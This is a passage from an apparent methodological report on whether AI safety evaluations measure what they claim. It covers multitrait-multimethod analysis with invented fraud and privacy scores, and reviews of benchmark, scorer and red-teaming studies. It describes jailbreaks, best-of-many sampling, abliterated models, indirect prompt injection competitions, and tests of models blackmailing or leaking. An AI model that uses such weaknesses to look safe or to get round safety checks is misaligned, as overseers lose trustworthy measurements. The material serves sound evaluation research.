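Campbell and Fiske read the matrix by four criteria.

1. *Tests of the same construct by different methods correlate clearly above zero, and strongly enough to be worth pursuing.* This is convergent validity. If it is missing, at least one test doesn't measure the construct, or the construct is not a single thing.
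2. *These correlations are higher than those between tests that share neither construct nor method.* Otherwise a test agrees with its supposed partner no better than with an unrelated test, and nothing shows that it measures its own construct in particular.
3. *They are also higher than the correlations between different constructs tested by the same method.* Otherwise the way the evaluator runs the test affects the scores more than its subject does. Campbell and Fiske thought this failure was typical of psychological tests.
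4. *The constructs relate to each other in the same pattern whichever methods are used.* If fraud scores follow privacy scores more closely than self-harm scores on fixed prompts, they should do so in red teaming too. Otherwise a finding about which harms go together holds only for the method that produced it.

The last three criteria concern discriminant validity, meaning that tests of different constructs can be told apart. Psychologists have rejected tests for lacking it. In a 1936 study, the subtests of a "social intelligence" test correlated with each other at 0.23 to 0.31, but at 0.29 to 0.40 with subtests of general mental alertness that used different tasks. There was therefore no sign of a separate social intelligence.

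In *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, a guide for students, Trochim adds that each test's reliability should be the highest value in its part of the table. He compares reading the matrix to a physician reading an X-ray, and accepts that two competent readers may reach different conclusions.

### Fraud and privacy across 30 models

Suppose the company's evaluators test 30 existing models for assistance with fraud and for privacy breaches (revealing someone's personal information without permission). They test each construct with fixed prompts, simulated conversations and human red teaming, so every model gets six scores. Higher scores mean more harmful behaviour. To estimate reliability, they repeat each test with new prompts, dialogues or teams. All the numbers below are invented.

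| | Fraud, prompts | Fraud, conversations | Fraud, red teaming | Privacy, prompts | Privacy, conversations | Privacy, red teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fraud, prompts** | (0.90) | | | | | |
| **Fraud, conversations** | **0.70** | (0.85) | | | | |
| **Fraud, red teaming** | **0.62** | **0.66** | (0.75) | | | |
| **Privacy, prompts** | *0.60* | 0.45 | 0.37 | (0.88) | | |
| **Privacy, conversations** | 0.43 | *0.55* | 0.40 | **0.30** | (0.80) | |
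| **Privacy, red teaming** | 0.35 | 0.40 | *0.50* | **0.22** | **0.26** | (0.70) |

Reliabilities are in brackets. Bold marks the same construct tested by different methods, and italics mark different constructs tested by the same method. Plain numbers are for different constructs tested by different methods.

Correlations between the fraud tests range from 0.62 to 0.70, higher than any correlation between fraud and privacy, whether the methods differ (0.35 to 0.45) or match (0.50 to 0.60). Fraud therefore passes the first three criteria. The fourth can't be applied because it requires a pattern of relations among at least three constructs, and two constructs have only one relation between them.

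The three privacy tests fail the check for measuring the same thing. They correlate with each other at only 0.22 to 0.30, and with 30 models a correlation has to exceed about 0.36 to differ significantly from zero. Each privacy test also correlates more strongly with every fraud test than with either of the other privacy tests. For example, scores for revealing personal data in conversation correlate at 0.55 with fraud scores in conversation, but at only 0.30 with privacy scores on fixed prompts.

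Measurement noise does not explain the low correlations for privacy. Dividing an observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities estimates what the correlation would be if both tests were perfectly reliable. This correction raises the privacy correlations only to between 0.28 and 0.36.

### What the evaluator may conclude

For fraud, the evaluator may treat the three methods as measuring something in common. All three will usually rank two models in the same order. If they disagree about a new model, the evaluator can check whether the attackers' effort, the scorer or the model itself is the cause before suspecting that one test measures something else.

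The evidence that this common part is specific to fraud is weaker. The lowest correlation between fraud tests (0.62) barely exceeds the highest correlation between tests that share only a method (0.60), and with 30 models the 95% interval around 0.62 runs from 0.33 to 0.80. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), which applied the matrix to two personality questionnaires given to language models, required the correlation between matching scales to exceed the others in its row and column by more than 0.40 on average. The fraud tests would fail that standard, because their average correlation of 0.66 is only 0.26 above the average for tests that measure different things by different methods (0.40).

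The evaluator should not combine the privacy scores into one rating, or use a good score on one privacy test to excuse a bad score on another. These results don't show whether the models are safe with personal data. Campbell and Fiske list three explanations for why two tests of the same construct might disagree: neither test works, only one works, or the construct is not a single thing. Having three methods lets the evaluator narrow this down a little. If only the red teaming were faulty, the prompts and the conversations should still agree well with each other, and they don't. So either at least two of the tests are poor measures of privacy, or "privacy" covers several things.

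### Splitting a score into construct, method and error

Campbell and Fiske compared correlations by eye. Later researchers turned the same idea into confirmatory factor models, which specify unobserved quantities, or factors, behind the scores and estimate how strongly each score depends on them. *Method Effects and the Meaning of Measurement* gives the general equation, which for a single test amounts to

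score = constant + *λ* × construct + *γ* × method + error.

The loading *λ* is the weight of the construct in the score, and *γ* is the weight of the method. If all the variables are standardized and the construct, method and error are uncorrelated, the construct accounts for *λ*² of the variance in scores across models and the method for *γ*².

The shares of variance can be estimated roughly by hand from the invented table, assuming that the three methods are unrelated and that all tests of a construct have the same loadings. The correlation between two fraud tests that use different methods then equals the construct's share, which averages 66%. For privacy it averages 26%. When a fraud test and a privacy test share a method, their average correlation rises from 0.40 to 0.55, so the method's share is 15%, if it is the same for both constructs. The share of noise is one minus the reliability.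 The rest is reproducible but specific to one combination of construct and method.

| Share of the differences between models | Fraud | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Construct, common to all three methods | 66% | 26% |
| Method, common to both constructs | 15% | 15% |
| Reproducible, but found in one test only | 2% | 38% |
| Noise | 17% | 21% |

The large difference is in the third row. Each privacy test measures something consistently when the evaluators repeat it, but the other two privacy tests miss most of it. Better scoring or more prompts would not fix that.

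The same calculation weakens the result for fraud. Dividing the average correlation between fraud and privacy tests by different methods by the square root of the two construct shares estimates the correlation between the constructs themselves:

0.40 / √(0.66 × 0.26) = 0.97.

What the privacy tests measure in common is almost indistinguishable from what the fraud tests measure in common. A single general tendency to comply with harmful requests would produce these numbers if the fraud tests measured it well and the privacy tests measured it badly. Fraud would then meet the criteria partly because privacy is a poor comparison.

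Campbell and Fiske discuss a similar case, in which test-takers answered verbal and pictorial questions about mechanical and electrical facts. One analyst attributed 61% of the systematic differences between people to a general factor, about 21% to the form of the question and about 12% to its subject. The general factor could have been practical experience or skill with multiple-choice answer sheets, and Campbell and Fiske considered it uninterpretable without more distinct methods and subjects. The evaluators here could add a construct they expect to be unrelated to fraud, such as refusing harmless requests about tax law.

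#### Trouble with estimating the models

The fullest factor model has a factor for every construct and every method, and lets constructs correlate with other constructs and methods with other methods. Many psychologists regard it as the ideal, but Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* that it often fails in practice. The estimation may never reach a solution, or may reach an impossible one, such as one with a negative variance. This happens even with artificial data created to fit the model.

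For the invented matrix, the model cannot be estimated because the model has 22 unknowns (12 loadings, 6 error variances and 4 correlations between factors) and six scores supply only 21 variances and covariances.

A more stable alternative takes one method as the reference and gives it no method factor. Geiser, Bishop and Lockhart (2015), in *Collapsing factors in multitrait-multimethod models*, explain that the construct then means whatever the reference method measures, and the remaining method factors describe how the other methods differ from it. They recommend this when the methods are fixed and differ in kind, as fixed prompts and red teaming do. An evaluator who considered human red teaming the best measure of fraud help could make it the reference and estimate how much the fixed prompts miss. Using a reference method cuts the unknowns in the example to 18. The choice of reference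 matters because making the fixed prompts the reference would redefine fraud help as whatever they measure.

Geiser and colleagues tested several models on simulated data with one construct, three methods and samples of 250 or 1,000. The model with correlated factors for all three methods failed to reach a solution in 34% to 36% of attempts, while models that matched how the data were generated failed in less than 1%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the larger model, because none of the data were generated from it. The wrong model also often fit acceptably by the usual measures, which is more worrying for anyone reading a published analysis. Sometimes a method factor "collapsed", with none of its loadings distinguishable from zero. The supposedly general construct then becomes specific to that method, which acts as the reference method even though the researcher didn't choose it.

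Marsh and colleagues prefer to apply the original criteria more rigorously. They use several measurements for each combination of construct and method, estimate correlations free of measurement error, and then formally test whether the correlations that should be higher are. This avoids most of the estimation failures. They still advise using more than 200 subjects and preferably three or more constructs, and their own demonstration used 18,047 school students. No evaluator has 200 unrelated frontier models. With 30, the data can support little more than the table of plain correlations and the hand calculation, and both describe these 30 models rather than provide firm estimates.

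### When the subjects are models

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied the logic of the matrix to 56 benchmarks and 53 models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, and often found weak agreement between safety benchmarks with the same label. They could not fill in a complete matrix because benchmark designers don't coordinate their constructs and methods. They instead grouped benchmarks by what each is supposed to measure, and compared methods only where several methods covered the same construct.

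A full matrix takes a lot of work to produce. Running five human campaigns for each construct on 30 models would make 300 campaigns, or up to 600 working days at two days each. Five campaigns can only give scores of 0%, 20%, 40% and so on, which is one reason to expect low reliability from red teaming.

Models are also less independent of one another than the people in a psychological study usually are, because several may share a developer, training data or a base model. The 53 models belonged to 31 families, and Desai and colleagues calculated their uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole families instead of single models. In a small sample, these relationships can add a lot of uncertainty. If the 30 invented models came from 12 families whose members behaved identically, the interval around the correlation of 0.62 would widen from 0.33–0.80 to 0.07–0.88.

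The choice of models affects the correlations too. If every model in the sample almost never helps with fraud, the remaining differences are mostly noise and even good tests will not agree. Desai and colleagues excluded four benchmarks on which the best model scored hardly better than the middle one. Mixing very small models with the largest ones can have the opposite effect, making almost any two tests agree.

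General capability can make the three tests agree even if they don't measure willingness. A small model may fail to write a convincing scam in all three, while a large one may recognize a disguised request in all three. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that factors extracted from benchmark scores are often proxies for model size, a problem with no equivalent in human populations. Desai and colleagues did not control for general ability when comparing different constructs, but suggest doing so in later work.

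An evaluator with a separate measure of capability can subtract its influence. If capability correlates at *c* with both of two tests that correlate at *r*, the correlation that remains is

(*r* − *c*²) / (1 − *c*²).

For the fraud tests, with *r* = 0.66, this gives 0.47 if *c* is 0.60 and 0.22 if *c* is 0.75. The correction can be too large. If the developers of the most capable models also train them most carefully to refuse, controlling for capability also removes some real differences in willingness.

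Shared procedures can inflate agreement in the same way. Campbell and Fiske analysed a study in which staff and teammates rated how assertive trainee psychologists were. Their ratings correlated at 0.71, but the staff had seen the teammates' ratings first. The teammates' ratings correlated at 0.46 with the trainees' self-ratings, which were made separately. AI evaluators link their methods in a similar way when they add successful red-team prompts to a benchmark or use one model to score all the tests.

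### Agreement in rank order is not agreement about the rate

A correlation measures how models score relative to one another and does not depend on the level of their scores. Suppose five models give harmful answers to 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.4% and 0.5% of fixed prompts, and 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10% of their simulated conversations contain a harmful answer. The correlation between the two sets of rates is 1. But if the tolerated rate is 1%, all five models pass on the prompts and fail on the conversations.

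The four criteria can't detect this. Marsh and colleagues note that later researchers added a check on whether methods agree in their average level, and a release decision needs at least that check. For each pair of tests, the evaluators could also count how many of the 30 models fall on the same side of the limit on both. A gap in level between two tests doesn't necessarily mean that either is wrong, because the methods count different units.

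The matrix is even less informative about a single model. At the average fraud correlation of 0.66, knowing a model's score on one test reduces the typical error in predicting its score on another by only a quarter, since √(1 − 0.66²) is 0.75. A new model may also not follow the pattern. If its developer trained it on prompts like those in the benchmark, its benchmark score could improve with no change in how it responds to a red team, and correlations among 30 older models wouldn't reveal this. For the invented assistant, the matrix supports treating the clean benchmark result and the two successful human campaigns as evidence about related behaviour, but the company can't use it to decide which to believe.

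### Constructs with several parts

Low agreement between tests is a problem only if they should agree. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which combines five signs of a newborn's condition and can be useful even if those signs don't correlate with each other. They think safety constructs are more likely than capabilities to work this way, because what counts as safe can depend on the task, the user and the setting.

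Privacy in the invented example could easily be such a construct. Suppose the fixed prompts ask for a private person's home address, the simulated users try to learn what someone else told the assistant in confidence, and the red-teamers try to extract personal records from the training data. A model could be good at preventing one of these breaches and bad at preventing another. The evaluators would have changed the kind of breach along with the method, and either change could explain the low correlations. To find out which does, they would have to test each kind of breach by at least two methods. If the methods agree within each kind, the company should replace its single privacy claim with three claims, each with its own tolerated rate.

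An apparent method effect can also be a real hazard. Campbell and Fiske accepted that an influence one tester wants to remove may be what another wants to study, and Marsh and colleagues recommend giving traits and methods equal standing in the matrix. If some models do worse in conversations on both fraud and privacy, they may be relaxing their limits as a dialogue goes on. An evaluator who wanted to measure only fraud help would subtract that effect, but the company has to count it because the public will use the assistant in conversations.

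## What studies across safety tests have found

Several research teams have compared safety tests on real models, but none has applied fixed prompts, conversations and red teaming to every construct, as in the invented matrix. Benchmark designers often skip such comparisons. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 35.2% of the benchmarks included a comparison with similar benchmarks, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Among benchmarks that defined what they measured, 47.8% had contested definitions, and the reviewers give "harmlessness" as one example. Alignment benchmarks made up 8.1% of the sample, so the figures mainly describe other kinds of test.

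Four studies from 2026 provide most of the evidence on safety. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, recombined the prompts and scorers of five benchmarks. Desai and colleagues compared a much larger collection of benchmarks by what they are supposed to measure. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared tests of agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, changed both the question format and the scaffold, the software that passes a task to the model and collects its answers.

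| Study | Models | Safety tests | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and Hadfield-Menell | 13 | 5 benchmarks of harmful requests | Every prompt set with every scorer |
| Desai and colleagues | 53 | 39 safety benchmarks (and 17 of capability) | Benchmarks with the same label or the same answer format |
| Wang and colleagues | up to 22 | 4 agent-safety benchmarks | Rankings by different tests, before and after adjusting for knowledge |
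| Gringras | 6 | 4 benchmarks of different properties | The same questions in two formats and four scaffolds |

### Changing the scorer or the answer format

The five benchmarks that Khan and Hadfield-Menell chose all take their harm categories from AI providers' usage policies, so a reader might expect them to measure roughly the same thing. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers marked that answer, so any difference between two scorers on one set of prompts comes from the scoring.

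The scorer from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark rated 97.4% of the answers to that benchmark's prompts unsafe. The other four scorers rated about 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% of the same answers unsafe. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts almost anything that resembles an answer as unsafe, while the strictest scorer, from JailbreakBench, requires specific harmful details.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell calculated how much each model's unsafe rate varied when they changed only the scorer and when they changed only the prompts. The median standard deviation was 0.155 for scorers and 0.099 for prompts. The scorer mattered more for 8 of the 13 models (p = 0.05), but they call the comparison suggestive because their sample is small. Each scorer combines a judge model, rubric, scale, threshold and examples, and the experiment can't show which of these matters most.

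Scorers with strict, explicit thresholds gave steadier results. The unsafe rate under the JailbreakBench scorer had a standard deviation of 0.056 across prompt sets, compared with 0.142 for StrongREJECT, which combines ratings of how specific and how convincing an answer is. The difference may partly be arithmetic, because if a scorer rarely labels answers unsafe, its unsafe rate can't vary much.

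Scorers' disagreement varied with the prompts and was greatest on HarmEval, whose designers had selected prompts with a toxicity filter. Such a filter picks out offensive wording, but an offensively worded request may not have a clearly safe or unsafe answer. Many of the disputed answers explained a harmful practice, such as using surveillance cameras to obtain private information, without giving instructions.

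The hypothetical company could check its scorer without running the assistant again, by having a second scorer with a different rubric mark the 520 benchmark answers and 300 dialogues it already has.

Gringras changed what the models saw as well. Five models answered the same 220 questions in multiple-choice form and in their own words, with these results:

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
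|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (resisting pressure to agree with the user) | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ (avoiding social stereotypes) | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The models' ranking also changed with the question format. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy best in multiple-choice form (57.1%), and Claude Opus 4.6 did best in open-ended form (75.0%). *SafetyRepro* reports similar reversals on five benchmarks, including TruthfulQA and BBQ, where choices such as the prompt template or scoring rule were enough to change which of two models looked safer.

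Answer format and scorer changed together, as Gringras acknowledges, so these shifts of 5 to 20 points cannot be attributed to format alone. A program read the chosen letter in the multiple-choice version, while another model judged the open-ended answers. A judge equally lenient on every subject would not have lowered the MMLU score, but each benchmark had its own grading instructions, so leniency could have varied between them.

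In a related result, Desai and colleagues found that sharing a score format predicted how similarly two benchmarks rank models more strongly than sharing a concept did. The regression coefficients were 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they reduced format to two categories, scored by a language model or not, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and concept no longer improved the prediction. Only one of the three concepts they studied, refusal, concerns safety; the other two were reasoning and comprehension.

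Tests of bias showed the same pattern. Two versions of one benchmark, one about race and one about gender, ranked models more similarly than two different benchmarks about gender did. Under Campbell and Fiske's criteria, scores on such tests depend more on the test's design than on the kind of bias it is named for.

### Agreement about the same harm

Khan and Hadfield-Menell also ran an exploratory multitrait-multimethod analysis, with harm categories as the constructs and benchmarks as the methods. They compared the average correlation between different benchmarks of one harm with the average correlation between that harm and other harms on the same benchmark.

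| Harm | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
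| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

In the first four rows the left-hand figure is only slightly higher, as it should be if the benchmarks measure the harm in question. But with 13 models, a correlation of 0.84 has a 95% interval from about 0.54 to 0.95, so fraud's lead of 0.03 is hardly distinguishable from the malware category's deficit of 0.03. The first seven rows fit a simpler explanation, a general tendency to comply with harmful requests whatever their topic.

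The benchmarks disagree in the last three rows. Privacy has a gap of almost 0.4, and an evaluator who changed the privacy benchmark could easily change which models looked safest. Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched the categories by name only, so "privacy" prompts in two benchmarks may test quite different things. The invented company has the same problem with its three privacy tests.

Desai and colleagues found much less agreement overall. Benchmarks labelled as tests of refusal, bias or unsafe-content detection often had correlations near or below zero with others of the same label. They also tried to predict each model's result on individual questions, first from one trait shared by a pair of benchmarks and then from a separate trait for each. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction, using separate traits improved accuracy by 0.032 for pairs of safety benchmarks with the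 same label, but by only 0.012 for pairs of capability benchmarks.

The two studies differ partly because of what they grouped together. All five of Khan and Hadfield-Menell's benchmarks test whether a model helps with something harmful, while a label like "bias" covers tasks with little in common. That can't explain the disagreement among refusal benchmarks, but the choice of models probably contributes. Three of Khan and Hadfield-Menell's 13 models were "abliterated", meaning someone had removed their tendency to refuse. Two of these ranked among the four least safe models under every combination of prompts and scorer that could distinguish between models. Such extreme cases raise the correlation between almost any two tests of refusal.

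The middle of the ranking was far less stable. One model fine-tuned for finance ranged across nine of the 13 positions, depending on the prompts and scorer. A developer is more likely to be choosing between two models from the middle of the ranking than between an abliterated model and a very cautious one.

### Safety scores that follow capability

Some benchmarks with a safety label mostly measure how capable a model is. In one BBQ question, for example, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype or just reasoning badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). This matters because BBQ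 accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

Capability can also make a model look less safe. In a second bias test, models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from details including race and gender, and are penalised if their predictions differ between groups. A model that knows more about actual inequality may score worse. Benchmarks of privacy and unsafe behaviour also had strong negative correlations with capability. Adjusting for capability can therefore raise or lower a model's apparent safety, depending on the test.

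A model can also score well on an agent safety test because it is incompetent. AgentHarm gives a model harmful tasks with several steps and measures how much of each task it completes, so a model that tries to do harm and fails counts as safe. In a comparison of 18 models by Wang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score, 0.89 out of 1, but nearly the lowest score on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge. On R-Judge, which asks models to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe, it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless. Both caution and incompetence may have contributed to its high AgentHarm score.

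The scoring formula can hide such behaviour. R-Judge reports F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model finds). Of its 571 records, 52.7% are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, which gives

F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690.

Five of the 21 real models scored lower than they would have by giving every record the same label, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. Giving every record the same label scores 0.5 on balanced accuracy, the average success rate on safe and unsafe records, which is no better than guessing.

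The choice of formula affects whether R-Judge appears to measure capability. Scores on the knowledge test MMLU correlated at 0.76 with F1 but only at 0.16 with the share of harmless records correctly recognised. An evaluator checking whether a safety test is really a capability test has to examine the published score itself, since another score calculated from the same answers can relate differently to capability.

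Wang and colleagues then averaged MMLU and GPQA into a measure of knowledge and adjusted for it. Knowledge correlated at 0.60 with success on ordinary customer-service tasks, and none of the three safety benchmarks with enough data detectably improved the prediction beyond knowledge alone. The safety scores may still contain extra information, because a study of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of about 0.62 and is more likely to miss a weaker one. The adjustment also doesn't account for planning or tool use, because MMLU and GPQA measure what a model knows.

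### Correlations from a handful of models

Across 18 models, the same project found almost no correlation (+0.02) between avoiding harmful tasks on AgentHarm and recognising harmless records on R-Judge. An early result from seven models had looked like an important trade-off, with a correlation of −0.64. In that smaller sample, models that completed fewer harmful tasks were worse at recognising harmless records, which could easily have been explained as overcaution.

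Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18 models, and a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Even the correlation across all 18 was unstable, and leaving out one developer's models could move it to anywhere between −0.22 and +0.39. The usual formula for a correlation of −0.64 in seven models gives a 95% interval from −0.94 to +0.22, which includes zero, so the evidence for a trade-off was weak even at the time.

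Correlations between capability and safety scores were just as fragile. In a sample of 21 models, more knowledgeable models tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44. The correlation weakened to −0.16 when the researchers expanded the sample to 40 models, although the uncertainty was too large to establish a real change. A company that compares its tests on half a dozen of its own models is likely to find correlations that disappear when it adds more models.

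### Generalizability theory and the overall safety score

Suppose a teacher ranks pupils by their average mark on four essays. Some pupils do better because they write better, and others because the topics suited them. New topics would suit different pupils, but the better writers would keep their advantage. Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, estimates how much of the variation in the averages comes from writing ability rather than the choice of topics.

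Gringras applied it to models in place of pupils, with benchmarks and scaffolds as the conditions that might change. A benchmark that is hard for every model doesn't alter the ranking. The ranking becomes unreliable when one model does well on bias and badly on sycophancy and another does the reverse. For a study with *s* scaffolds and *b* benchmarks, the generalizability coefficient is

*G* = *M* / [*M* + *S*/*s* + *B*/*b* + *R*/(*s* × *b*)].

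*M* is the variance of the models' underlying averages. *S* is the variance that arises because scaffolds suit some models better than others, *B* is the corresponding variance for benchmarks, and *R* is the remaining variance. A *G* of 1 means that new benchmarks and scaffolds would leave the ranking unchanged, and a *G* of 0 means that the averages don't distinguish the models. Adding benchmarks raises *G* because *B* is divided by a larger number.

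With four scaffolds and four benchmarks, *G* was 0.251. *M* was estimated at 0.00069, equivalent to a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points between models. For *G* to be 0.251, the other terms must add up to a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, so the choice of tests added more variation to the averages than the differences between models did. Gringras projects that eight scaffolds and 12 benchmarks would raise *G* to 0.51. If nearly all the variation from the choice of tests comes from *B*, raising *G* to 0.80 would take nearly 50 benchmarks.

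These projections are rough because *G* is uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.879, so the average could be anywhere from useless to very good. The calculation used only five models because the sixth had no valid sycophancy results. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raised the estimate to 0.58, and a method that could include all six models gave 0.37, but both intervals still reached zero.

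The first version of the study, published in March 2026, reported a coefficient of 0.000, with an interval from 0 to 0.752, and concluded that safety rankings "reverse completely" across benchmarks. The original result didn't support that conclusion, because the method estimates *M* by subtraction and researchers normally record a negative estimate as zero. A coefficient of zero therefore doesn't show that the models are equally safe or that their order reverses. Gringras later excluded faulty records, including 2,000 sycophancy answers that came from the wrong version of Google's Gemini, and the October revision reports a coefficient of 0.251. Khan and Hadfield-Menell still cite the study for "near-zero" generalizability.

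The four benchmarks measure bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and whether a model refuses the right requests, so there is no reason to expect them to rank models in the same order. The low coefficient is therefore a reason to distrust an overall safety score, but it doesn't imply that two tests of fraud would disagree. It is compatible with Khan and Hadfield-Menell's correlations of about 0.8 within a single harm.

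Evaluators can apply the same formula to one construct, treating the three methods as the conditions that change. In the invented matrix, the average correlation between fraud tests was 0.66. If the evaluators standardise the scores and average them over the three methods, the coefficient is 0.66 / (0.66 + 0.34/3), or 0.85. For privacy, with an average correlation of 0.26, it is 0.51. The averaged scores would therefore rank the 30 models fairly reliably on fraud but not on privacy.

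### Evidence from more than one kind of test

Almost all of these results compare benchmarks with other benchmarks. Desai and colleagues left out all multi-turn tests to save computing time, and none of the four studies includes human red teaming. Evidence comparing benchmarks, conversations and red teaming on the same models is therefore scarce and covers only parts of the comparison.

In the largest such study, *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) replaced fixed prompts with new ones. They had a model write harmful requests based on documented incidents, then selected the requests that best separated strong models from weak ones. They compared the resulting ranking with an existing leaderboard's safety ranking using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The result was −0.016, so the leaderboard's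 ranking did not predict the new one.

Deniz and colleagues traced this to the leaderboard's mixture of tests. Seven of its nine safety tests measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and two check whether its output contains harmful language. A model that refuses produces little output for those two to assess. With the seven refusal tests alone, τ rose to 0.670, so about 84% of pairs were in the same order. The explanation fits this leaderboard well but is less convincing as a general rule, because on HELM Safety, another leaderboard, the mixed average agreed slightly better with the new prompts than the refusal tests did (0.600 against 0.511, for ten models).

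The scores changed as well as the ranking. Llama 3.3 70B scored 93.8% on the old leaderboard and 51.7% on the new prompts, while Qwen 3.5 27B went from 85.6% to 99.1%. The researchers selected the new prompts for difficulty, so these percentages don't estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use. The experiment also only partly resembles red teaming, because every model in the final comparison received the same prompts and nobody adapted them to its answers.

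Wang and colleagues came closer to comparing two different methods. They gave 19 models AgentHarm's multi-step tasks and 50 forbidden requests wrapped in three published jailbreaks (texts designed to get around safety training). After they adjusted for knowledge, the correlation between the two safety scores was 0.72. This is encouraging evidence that compliance with harmful requests carries over from conversation to action. But the interval is wide (0.17 to 0.97 when they resampled developers), and language models from the same company graded both tests. The jailbreaks were also fixed texts, so the result doesn't show how scores on either test relate to results against a person who keeps trying new approaches.

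Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison between single-message and conversation tests in *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety*. They tested 13 open-weight models on 715 single messages and 100 four-turn dialogues covering the same ten areas of risk to teenagers, and used the same automatic judge for both. The models' rankings on the two tests correlated at 0.732. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.30 to 0.91, and sharing a judge may have raised the correlation.

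InternLM2.5-20B ranked first on single messages and GLM-4-32B on dialogues. Even GLM-4-32B gave responses that partly or clearly facilitated the risk in 60% of the dialogues where the user first built up a relationship and then appealed to loyalty or secrecy. The user's four messages were fixed in advance, so the dialogues could reveal a failure to keep track of context, but not how a model would respond to a user who changes tactics.

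## Why human and automated red teaming reach different results

In the invented case, two of five people got the public assistant to help with fraud, while all ten automated campaigns failed. Chance could explain this. If people and programs were equally likely to succeed, both successes would fall among the five human campaigns about 10% of the time, because people ran both campaigns in 10 of the 105 possible pairs. But published studies also find large differences, with people doing better in some and programs doing better in others.

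*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) found that people did far better than programs at attacking models. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite, as did the tests in *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of a model trained to attack other models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues gave people and a search program the same tasks. The people won easily as a group but not as individuals.

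| Study | People | Programs | What the percentages count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 52% to 88% | 0% to 68% | Harmful requests that an attacker got a protected model to fulfil (four models) |
| Mulla and colleagues | 47.6% | 69.5% | Challenges that a user eventually solved |
| Nasr and colleagues | 100% as a group, 75% for the best individual | 69% | Scenarios in which an attack worked |
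| OpenAI | 13% | 84% | Scenarios in which an attack worked |

### Counting the best of several tries

If each try has an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who tries ten times has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, chance of succeeding at least once. The increase is smaller when the average chance is still 5% but varies between requests. If half the requests have a 10% chance per try and the other half have none, ten tries per request succeed at least once on about 33% of requests. If 5% of requests succeed every time and the rest never do, the rate stays at 5% however often the attacker tries.

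Chouldechova and colleagues found that unequal numbers of responses distorted one paper's comparison of two jailbreak methods. The paper reported that its new method worked on 89% of harmful requests, compared with 31% for an older one. The new method drew 392 responses to each request and kept the one that a scoring model ranked as most harmful, while the older method drew a single final response. A request with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 responses 98% of the time.

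They also sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat. They sent each request 50 times with the randomness of the model's answers set very high, and 83% of the requests got a harmful answer at least once. In an earlier study that allowed about 50 tries, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on this model, and most stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but there is very little evidence that a new method works if it can't clearly beat plain repetition.

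One project can count "attempts" in two ways. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. They used indirect prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Participants could test an attack and read the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. Their 8,648 successes were 3.2% of the 271,588 attempts, but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. Counting whole campaigns avoids this ambiguity.

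### People with several turns, programs with one

Li and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, tested four defences designed to make a small model, Llama 3 8B, refuse harmful requests. They compared experienced human red-teamers with six automated attacks, using 240 requests from HarmBench.

| Defence | People | Any of the six automated attacks | Best single automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
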